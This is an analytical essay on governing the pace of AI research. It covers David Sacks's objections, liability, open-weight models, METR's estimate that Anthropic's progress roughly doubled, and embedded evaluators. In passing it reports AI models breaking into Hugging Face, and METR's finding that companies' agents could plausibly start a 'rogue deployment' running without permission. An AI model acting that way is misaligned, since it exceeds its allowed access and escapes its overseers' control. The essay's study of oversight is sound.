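A waiting period, a power to block training and a treaty would each give a public body some control over how fast AI advances. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks such control would mainly protect the biggest companies from competition. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think society's safety depends much more on its institutions than on the speed of AI research. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

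### Sacks's case against mandatory pacing

Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September and Altman agreed, Sacks told their companies to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he refused to give them anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and of wanting an approval process that would override product liability. He also questioned METR's independence.

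Sacks also thinks people exaggerate the danger. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. After Amodei outlined his draft law in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

The federal government largely followed this approach in 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that congressional Republicans followed Trump, who had dismissed calls for regulation. On the day six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

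Opponents of pacing also fear that an American law would help China because it would bind only American developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States leads by six months. If a 60- to 90-day wait set a developer back by its full length, a single wait would use up a third to a half of that lead, and a few generations of models could use up all of it. The real loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait. But a law that applied to every new American model would still seriously handicap American developers if Chinese developers ignored it.

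This objection is hard to reconcile with Sacks's own advice, because if slowing down helps China, it does so whether Congress orders the slowdown or the companies choose it. His advice is easier to understand as a challenge to companies that he thinks are exaggerating the danger to win favourable rules. The advice also leaves the competitive problem unsolved.

A few people would oppose government control even if the danger were real. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes the technology newsletter Stratechery, which called a national or global regulatory regime on intelligence "deeply off-putting" and preferred to "roll the dice" on people working things out. It said that living freely matters as well as surviving. This view is coherent, but it lets some people accept a risk of death on behalf of everyone else.

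### Liability instead of approval

Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure. A company that sells a defective product has to pay the people the product injures. Where liability is strict, the injured people don't need to show that the company was careless. Constantin points out that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026.

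Liability has advantages over an approval process. No official has to guess which models are dangerous, and a start-up whose model harms nobody owes no damages. Liability also gives companies a reason to look for dangers that regulators haven't thought of.

Liability is much less useful for controlling the improvement loop. The models that broke into Hugging Face included one that OpenAI never meant to sell. Hugging Face might have had a negligence claim against OpenAI, but product liability fits poorly when a model is not on the market. A developer also doesn't injure anyone merely by speeding up its research, so it could take a great risk for years without facing a claim.

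Another problem is that liability gives companies good reasons to avoid ordinary accidents but much weaker reasons to avoid the very large disasters that worry Amodei most. If an AI system killed most of humanity, there would be nobody left to sue. Even in a smaller disaster, a company worth $50 billion loses no more by causing $500 billion of damage than by causing $50 billion, because it is bankrupt either way.

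Lawmakers can use both liability and regulation, as the EU does with strict liability and the AI Act. Amodei's November draft would keep careless developers liable, so Sacks's complaint that the companies want approval to replace liability does not fit it well.

### Would pacing rules shut out small developers?

The charge of regulatory capture includes two complaints. One, which Karpf and other supporters of regulation also make, is that Anthropic and OpenAI have too much influence over the rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), the journalist Timothy Noah calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to those two companies.

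Sacks also complains about cost. In reply to the November plan, he wrote that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. He thinks the plan would not work at all for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are now building (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

He is right that fixed costs take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose the duties cost $5 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, a company with $500 million would spend 1%, and a start-up with $10 million would spend 50%.

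But a start-up like that would normally fall below the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal. So would a bank that adapts a downloaded model to read loan applications. Amodei's November outline covers only frontier companies, so neither version would normally apply to the companies in Sacks's example.

Exemptions may work less well than intended. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that start-ups dispute whether the $500 million threshold in existing laws frees them from heavier burdens, and it recommends looking at what companies actually experience. Large customers, for example, might demand the same paperwork from every supplier. A company close to the threshold might also put off growing past it. Congress could discourage such delays by phasing the duties in gradually.

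Sacks's worry could become more realistic over time. As training methods improve, much smaller companies will be able to build models as capable as today's best. If officials switched to a capability threshold, as Anthropic wants, and kept it fixed, it would cover those companies unless Congress also kept the revenue and spending tests. A threshold that rose with the frontier would exempt them, but it could also exempt models able to help design biological weapons, which would still be dangerous even if newer models were better at it.

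For developers that the law does cover, the burden depends on the duty and on whether they publish their models' trained parameters, or weights.

| Duty in the November plan | Burden on a smaller frontier developer | Burden on an open-weight developer | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A larger share of its budget | Has to allow for users who remove the safeguards | One assessment for a model and its minor variants |
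| Outside testing | A delay may hold up its only product | Needs a final answer before publication, because nobody can recall downloaded copies | Public funding and a deadline for testers |
| Embedded evaluators | Few staff to answer questions and guard secrets | Much the same as for other developers until publication | Part-time evaluators shared between companies |
| Waiting period | May have to wait for a model that only matches its rivals' | Would probably have to delay publication | Exempting models no better than those already available |
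| Government power over pace | Fewer lawyers to challenge a decision | A block has to come before release to have much effect | Written reasons and quick appeals |

The waiting period is especially hard on open-weight developers. A company that sells access through its own servers can at least try to stop customers from using a new model to build better ones, but a developer loses that control once it publishes the weights. For the wait to be effective, an open-weight developer would therefore have to delay publication, while a closed competitor might start selling its model at once.

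The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) made a similar criticism of the June plan. It argued that requiring developers both to protect their weights and to pay for outside tests puts pressure on open-weight releases, and that most open-weight publishers cannot afford this as frontier developers can. It also said that Amodei never addressed this effect.

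### Open-weight models

Exempting every open-weight model would be a mistake. As VandeHei and Allen point out, AI safety advocates have long warned that people can download small models and customise them until few safeguards remain. A better exemption would cover models no more capable than those anyone can already download, since publishing another adds little danger. A large company releasing the most capable open-weight model yet would still have to pass the tests.

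Supporters of open weights argue that closed models are dangerous too. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's argument that outsiders may be unable to detect a closed model's failures, and that relying on a few such models creates "single points of failure". When many researchers can examine a model, they can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

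That is a good reason to let outsiders examine models, but it does not show that publishing a dangerous model is safe. If researchers find a flaw in a published model and release a corrected version, an attacker can still use the old one.

Anthropic replied three days later that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It did call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. The open letter defended distillation as a normal and widely used technique. A crackdown would protect Anthropic from low-cost imitators, so the charge of self-interest is stronger here than against risk assessments. But the other side has commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to developers of all kinds, and Parekh reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China and open-source AI all year.

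### Institutions before speed

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think that AI is important and that companies should not be left to manage it. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without becoming a separate species with a will of its own.

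In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the slower pace at which people and organisations change will determine how soon AI changes society.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If a drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials, instant discovery would still leave patients waiting eight years. Kapoor and colleagues think most people end their analysis there, when they should be asking whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

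Kapoor and colleagues criticise the chief executives of AI companies for assuming that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They say some of the industry's strongest critics assume the same and therefore see slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. They also disagree with people who want to keep institutions as they are, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

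They take full recursive self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it, but they doubt that it is close, because AI has improved much faster on tasks whose answers are easy to check than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, and the results could change their view.

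They also accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time". They differ from Amodei mainly over what should come first. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want society's safety to depend on keeping those models away from people or on every developer aligning its models properly. Their programme is to measure AI's actual benefits and harms, study how it disrupts work, reform institutions and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

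July's break-in supports them on this point. Hugging Face's defences worked even though OpenAI's had failed, and Hugging Face's would have been just as useful against a model from a company that ignored every pacing rule.

Slow adoption by institutions offers less protection against AI that does not need their cooperation. A hospital can take years to adopt a new tool, but an attacker can use AI against it without its approval. OpenAI's models likewise broke into Hugging Face without its cooperation. The improvement loop also runs inside a few companies that are unusually eager to adopt their own products. Kapoor and colleagues may be right that most of society will change slowly and still underestimate how quickly AI could change the companies that build it.

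### Resilience needs warning and time

Amodei's case for giving safety work time to keep up also applies to resilience. Extra time is worth more if institutions change slowly and society's safety depends on them, so Kapoor and colleagues' main premise also supports some kind of pacing.

In the week of November 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it worried cryptographers enough for them to form an emergency review group. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the US government and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

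Replacing encryption is the kind of resilience work Kapoor and colleagues want, and a rule about training could not accomplish it. But defenders were warned because Anthropic chose to disclose what a model had found before releasing the model. If a developer had published the weights of an equally capable model without testing it first, attackers could have started looking for the same weakness at the same time as defenders. Disclosure rules would make such warnings depend less on a company's choice, and delaying release would give defenders a head start.

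The head start would often be too short. Software companies can fix many flaws within 90 days, but replacing encryption across banks, hospitals and government departments takes years. Governments would have to begin such work long before a particular model made it urgent, whether or not they also set a speed limit.

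## Can the acceleration be measured well enough to trigger a rule?

A government that wants to act before a danger becomes urgent needs a way to tell when AI research has sped up. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, and OpenAI's strictest one is a fivefold rise. To enforce a threshold like Anthropic's, a regulator would have to be able to tell a doubling from, say, a 40% gain. In autumn 2026 METR tried to measure the pace at Anthropic, and the results show roughly how precise such a measurement can be.

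### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data while preparing to sell shares, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

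The records included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR never asked to try these models itself. It therefore depended on Anthropic's own scores. Each model's date was the first day most employees could use it, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is informative for only a few generations of models, because early ones fail nearly every task and later ones pass nearly every task. But if some models have taken both an easier benchmark and a harder one, a statistical model can use their results to put both benchmarks on a common scale, and then place every model on that scale, including models that never took the same tests. METR compared how fast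 Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

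Most but not all of the METR team shared the overall judgement, which compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It also rests on evidence that Anthropic removed before publication. All the figures concern well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and somebody can grade the result. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work.

### Why the estimates differ

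The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, because a common scale has to specify how much harder the hard tasks are than the easy ones. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 (the pace has hardly changed since 2025) to 2.9 (it has nearly tripled). METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

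METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that a comparison with them understates its progress. Whichever is right, a legal threshold of 1.5 would have applied to Anthropic under only one of the two methods, so a law would have to specify the method in advance.

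It also matters whether progress sped up for good or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and then grew at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A LessWrong user replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. A rule triggered by the growth rate would treat these cases differently, although both describe the same dozen or so months of data.

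METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These low expectations make it less likely that METR found acceleration because it hoped to. Overall, the evidence supports a real speed-up at Anthropic, probably a large one, but it can't reliably distinguish a speed-up of 1.5 times from one of 2 times.

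### How much of the increase comes from AI

A company can speed up its research by buying more chips or hiring more people as well as by using better AI. Compute was the easiest of these to check, because Anthropic keeps records of what it uses for training. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The effect of hiring is harder to separate from the effect of AI, because new colleagues and new AI agents both show up as more experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff reached no consensus. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. METR calls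 this a subjective estimate, and the reasons for it are not public.

If the pace doubled, 80% means that AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its old level, assuming the contributions can simply be added. They probably can't, because a new researcher with a good AI model may be worth several without one, and there is no single correct way to divide that gain between the researcher and the model. A law that depended on AI's share of the acceleration would therefore lead to disputes that more data could not settle.

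Researchers usually isolate a tool's effect by having people do some tasks with it and some without. METR ran such an experiment in early 2025 and found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. It began another that August with newer tools. By the following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The people who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate how much AI speeds up work. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and struggled to time developers who ran several agents at once.

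Asking people is easier but less reliable. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In informal emoji polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain for the company may be compatible, though. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, having neither worked on METR's assessment nor seen the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

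1. If compute and algorithmic efficiency both normally triple in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth instead of ninefold. If compute still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the usual speed.
2. Finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
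3. The easiest ideas go first. Keeping up the faster pace therefore takes ever more labour, and Cotra guesses that the gain researchers now need is around tenfold.

Cotra is surprised by how well this matches the staff's own estimate. The match is weak support, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour counted for two thirds of algorithmic progress instead of half, going three times as fast would take about five times the labour, not nine. Kwa (2026) worked in the other direction, starting from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic had reported. If the new code is as good as the old, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

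### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

METR had been questioning Anthropic's evidence on automated research since the company's risk report of February 2026. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not establish it, because the staff survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

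METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of information that came out later, including METR's own tests of the model. It asked Anthropic for larger surveys and for indicators that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

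By August, Anthropic was discussing acceleration directly, writing in its new public risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but Anthropic publicly stated that the speedup had not yet reached 2.

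In the first week of November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5, and the next day Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports Anthropic's next two statements. On November 9, the company wrote in the safety document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

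Zinner points out that both documents can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Anthropic's policy also allows for this, because its threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it observes.

Anthropic was probably right to say it had met the threshold. METR's best estimate is a doubling, and the policy requires only that AI is a plausible cause. Some doubt remains because Anthropic's threshold is twice the fastest pace it sustained without much help from AI, while METR compared recent progress with an average over about 19 months. If Anthropic's best stretch was 20% faster than that average, METR's ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

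Anthropic avoided this problem by relying on its expectations, which gave an earlier warning than measurements alone could have. But outsiders cannot check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic redacted those. A less cautious company with the same data could have expected a little less acceleration and said nothing. If a law based its threshold on a developer's own expectations, the developer could largely choose when the threshold had been crossed.

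### Why tests wear out

Developers once hoped to rely on tests of what a model can do, which take days, whereas establishing a rate of progress takes months. But by August, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models were passing nearly everything in Anthropic's best tests of research tasks. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

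One common measure is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take a person. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress cite an estimate that this length doubles every seven months. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 times as long as those today's best model can complete. After four doublings, or 28 months, models could complete even the longest tasks, and the test could no longer measure further progress. If progress were twice as fast, this would happen in 14 months, so evaluators would have to replace their tests sooner during an acceleration, when they most need reliable ones.

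Longer tests are also expensive to make. To find out that a task takes an expert a month, someone usually has to pay an expert to spend a month on it. One attempt is a poor guide to how long the task takes other experts, so evaluators need more attempts, and the next model may be out by the time they have enough.

A saturated test, one on which models already score near the maximum, can also mislead a regulator about the speed of progress. Once a model passes 95% of the tasks, its successor can gain at most five points, however much better it is. An index that relied on such tests would show progress slowing even while it was speeding up. Bot Mutiny reports that METR lists the saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among the limits of its assessment.

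### Doubts that the loop can run away

Even a perfectly measured doubling would not show that progress will keep accelerating. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps improve itself but estimates that the improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

A loop that weak would speed up progress but would not sustain itself. Suppose each unit of progress improves AI's research ability enough to produce another fifth of a unit. That fifth then produces a twenty-fifth, and so on, and the total approaches 1.25 units. With a tenth instead of a fifth, the total approaches 1.11. For the loop to sustain itself, each unit would have to produce at least one more.

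Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. Cotra also assumes that ideas get harder to find, but concludes that a team that has doubled its pace anyway must be getting an enormous amount of help. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

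In September, Naam argued, among other things, that nobody could see signs of acceleration. METR's assessment weakens that argument considerably but weakens his others much less, since a helpful but limited tool would produce a pace that doubles once and then stays level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is not public. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

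Fist and Khan fall between the two. They think progress might stay at its current rate because of shortages of compute or data, diminishing returns, or AI's failure to carry its skills over to messy tasks. But they also think a dramatic acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation. They cite a simple METR forecast in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

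They also see a way for the two camps to make a deal, because people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic like Naam gives up little by accepting limits that start at a level of automation he never expects to see, and someone as worried as Cotra gets protection if that level is reached. The sceptic would have to trust the measurement, however, because a faulty one could trigger the limits when nothing unusual had happened.

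### What a rule could use as its trigger

Some researchers doubt that anyone can write a good regulatory "red line" for the automation of AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured more transparency. Bodkin and colleagues quote one interviewee as saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself.

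A measured rate of acceleration is closest to what people fear, but it is too uncertain to trigger an automatic stop. Suppose a law set the threshold at a doubling of the pace, and future estimates were about as uncertain as METR's main one. If the agency had to be 95% confident that the pace had doubled, it could not act until the central estimate reached about 2.5. If the developer had to show that the pace had not doubled, the rule would apply once the central estimate reached about 1.4. Who bears the burden of proof would therefore matter more than whether Congress set the threshold at 2 or 2.2. The measurement also comes late, since METR needed about a year of data, so it would be a poor basis for closing a laboratory overnight but a good reason to send in inspectors or extend a wait that had already begun.

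Test scores are better suited to measuring particular abilities, such as whether a model can run a research project from start to finish without help. Each test should have an expiry date, and the agency would need harder, secret tests in reserve. A pass would be more informative than a failure, because a model that fails might pass with more compute or better tools.

The share of research that AI does is a useful measure because it changes early, but it depends heavily on how AI's role is defined. Anthropic's figure for work that Claude led in August was 26%, while Bodkin and colleagues report that AI at least collaborated on more than 90%. A company close to a limit could get under it by splitting a project into smaller tasks or recording more human approvals, though inspectors could catch some of this by checking a random sample of the work. Even an honestly reported share is a poor measure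 of speed, because AI could do most of the research while progress stayed level, as Naam expects. The share would work best as a trigger for more reporting and closer human review.

A fixed waiting period before a new model can be used for AI research needs the least measurement. An agency has to know when training ended and whether the new model is significantly more capable than the last, which is a much cruder judgement than how fast the whole company is improving. The same wait also becomes more restrictive when progress speeds up. If a developer trains a significantly better model every 180 days, a 60-day wait keeps the newest one out of research for a third of the time. If better models arrive every 90 days, that share rises to two thirds, and if they arrive every 60 days, staff can never use the newest model for research.

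That makes the calendar the best choice for the basic rule, with measured acceleration and the share of automated work as grounds for extending the wait. The drawback is that a calendar rule applies whether or not there is any danger. If Naam is right, every developer would lose some research time with each new model to prevent a runaway loop that would not have happened anyway.

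## Can outsiders check what happens inside a developer?

A waiting period is easy to define but hard for outsiders to check. If a developer promised to keep a new model out of AI research for 90 days, its customers, its rivals and the government couldn't tell whether it kept the promise, because all the relevant work happens on its own computers. Amodei's September essay calls embedded evaluators the "key step" for verifying any promise to slow down.

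### What an embedded evaluator does

Outside testers have usually received a finished model for a limited time and reported on what it can do. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access like an employee's, while the company is still training and using its models. Amodei gives these evaluators three duties: checking that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess whether its training methods produce models that behave as people intend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, talk directly to staff, and find dangers the company has overlooked.

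Good access does not make an evaluator independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, lists further conditions. A developer should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, and be able to go straight to the board. They also need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. The letter also calls for companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

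Bank supervision is the model for all this. American agencies assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, and many examiners work in the banks' offices. They are government staff, so the bank cannot choose or dismiss them, and it must open its records to them. An examiner who finds a problem reports it to the agency, which can order the bank to fix it, fine the bank or restrict its business.

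Even examiners backed by a regulatory agency do not always get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it still had 31 open supervisory findings. Examiners had seen many of its weaknesses, but their agency had not made the bank correct them in time. Evaluators embedded at an AI company have no such agency behind them.

### What Anthropic has set up

Anthropic took its first step towards hosting embedded evaluators on September 18, 2026, when it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early talks with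 others, including Hugging Face.

The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The team can investigate a few questions thoroughly, but it can't watch the whole company, which has more than 5,000 employees.

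Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the leading suppliers. METR took no payment for its work on acceleration at Anthropic, but it still depends on developers for access. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and let it use their models for free.

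Deep access also makes an evaluator worth attacking. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. Two months later, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets needs security about as good as theirs, which is hard for a nonprofit to achieve. Having evaluators work on the developer's own laptops and systems should reduce the risk.

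Other developers have endorsed embedding outside evaluators, but it is less clear what they have done. The forum's letter links to September statements in which the heads of xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported embedding. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its work with outside evaluators. The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to use an independent auditor or evaluator, but did not have to give them an employee's access. None of Anthropic's rivals appears to have published comparable terms for embedded evaluators.

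### METR's trial with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the best test so far of outside assessment across the industry. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report about all four.

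METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. METR expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to block it, which METR considers a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the exercise at any time and for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had left. Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details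 were removed without a note.

All four companies that the report names stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left. A company can also influence a report just by being free to leave.

METR says it relies on good relations with developers, which is partly why it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader commenting on its summary pointed out that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

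METR's candour makes its findings more believable, since it had little to gain by admitting any of this. The lack of comparisons between developers is a more serious problem. If several developers agreed to slow down, each would want to know which of the others was breaking the agreement, and they could not learn that from a report designed to avoid comparing them.

### Who controls the published report

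Anthropic's rights over METR's publications have differed between projects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether. METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced new terms in October. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave up its veto under the new terms.

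| METR's work in autumn 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded team, announced October 15 | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance |
| Review of misalignment risks, October 20 | Anthropic's private risk report | Veto the review or remove any part (it removed nothing) |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 5 | Extensive internal data, plus staff interviews | Remove any non-public information (it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative) |

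For the assessment of acceleration, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR used that right and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, including its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a good reason, since helping rivals speed up would defeat the purpose of pacing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers have most reason to see evidence when experts disagree about what it means. Cotra argues that publishing the evidence also lets other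 scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

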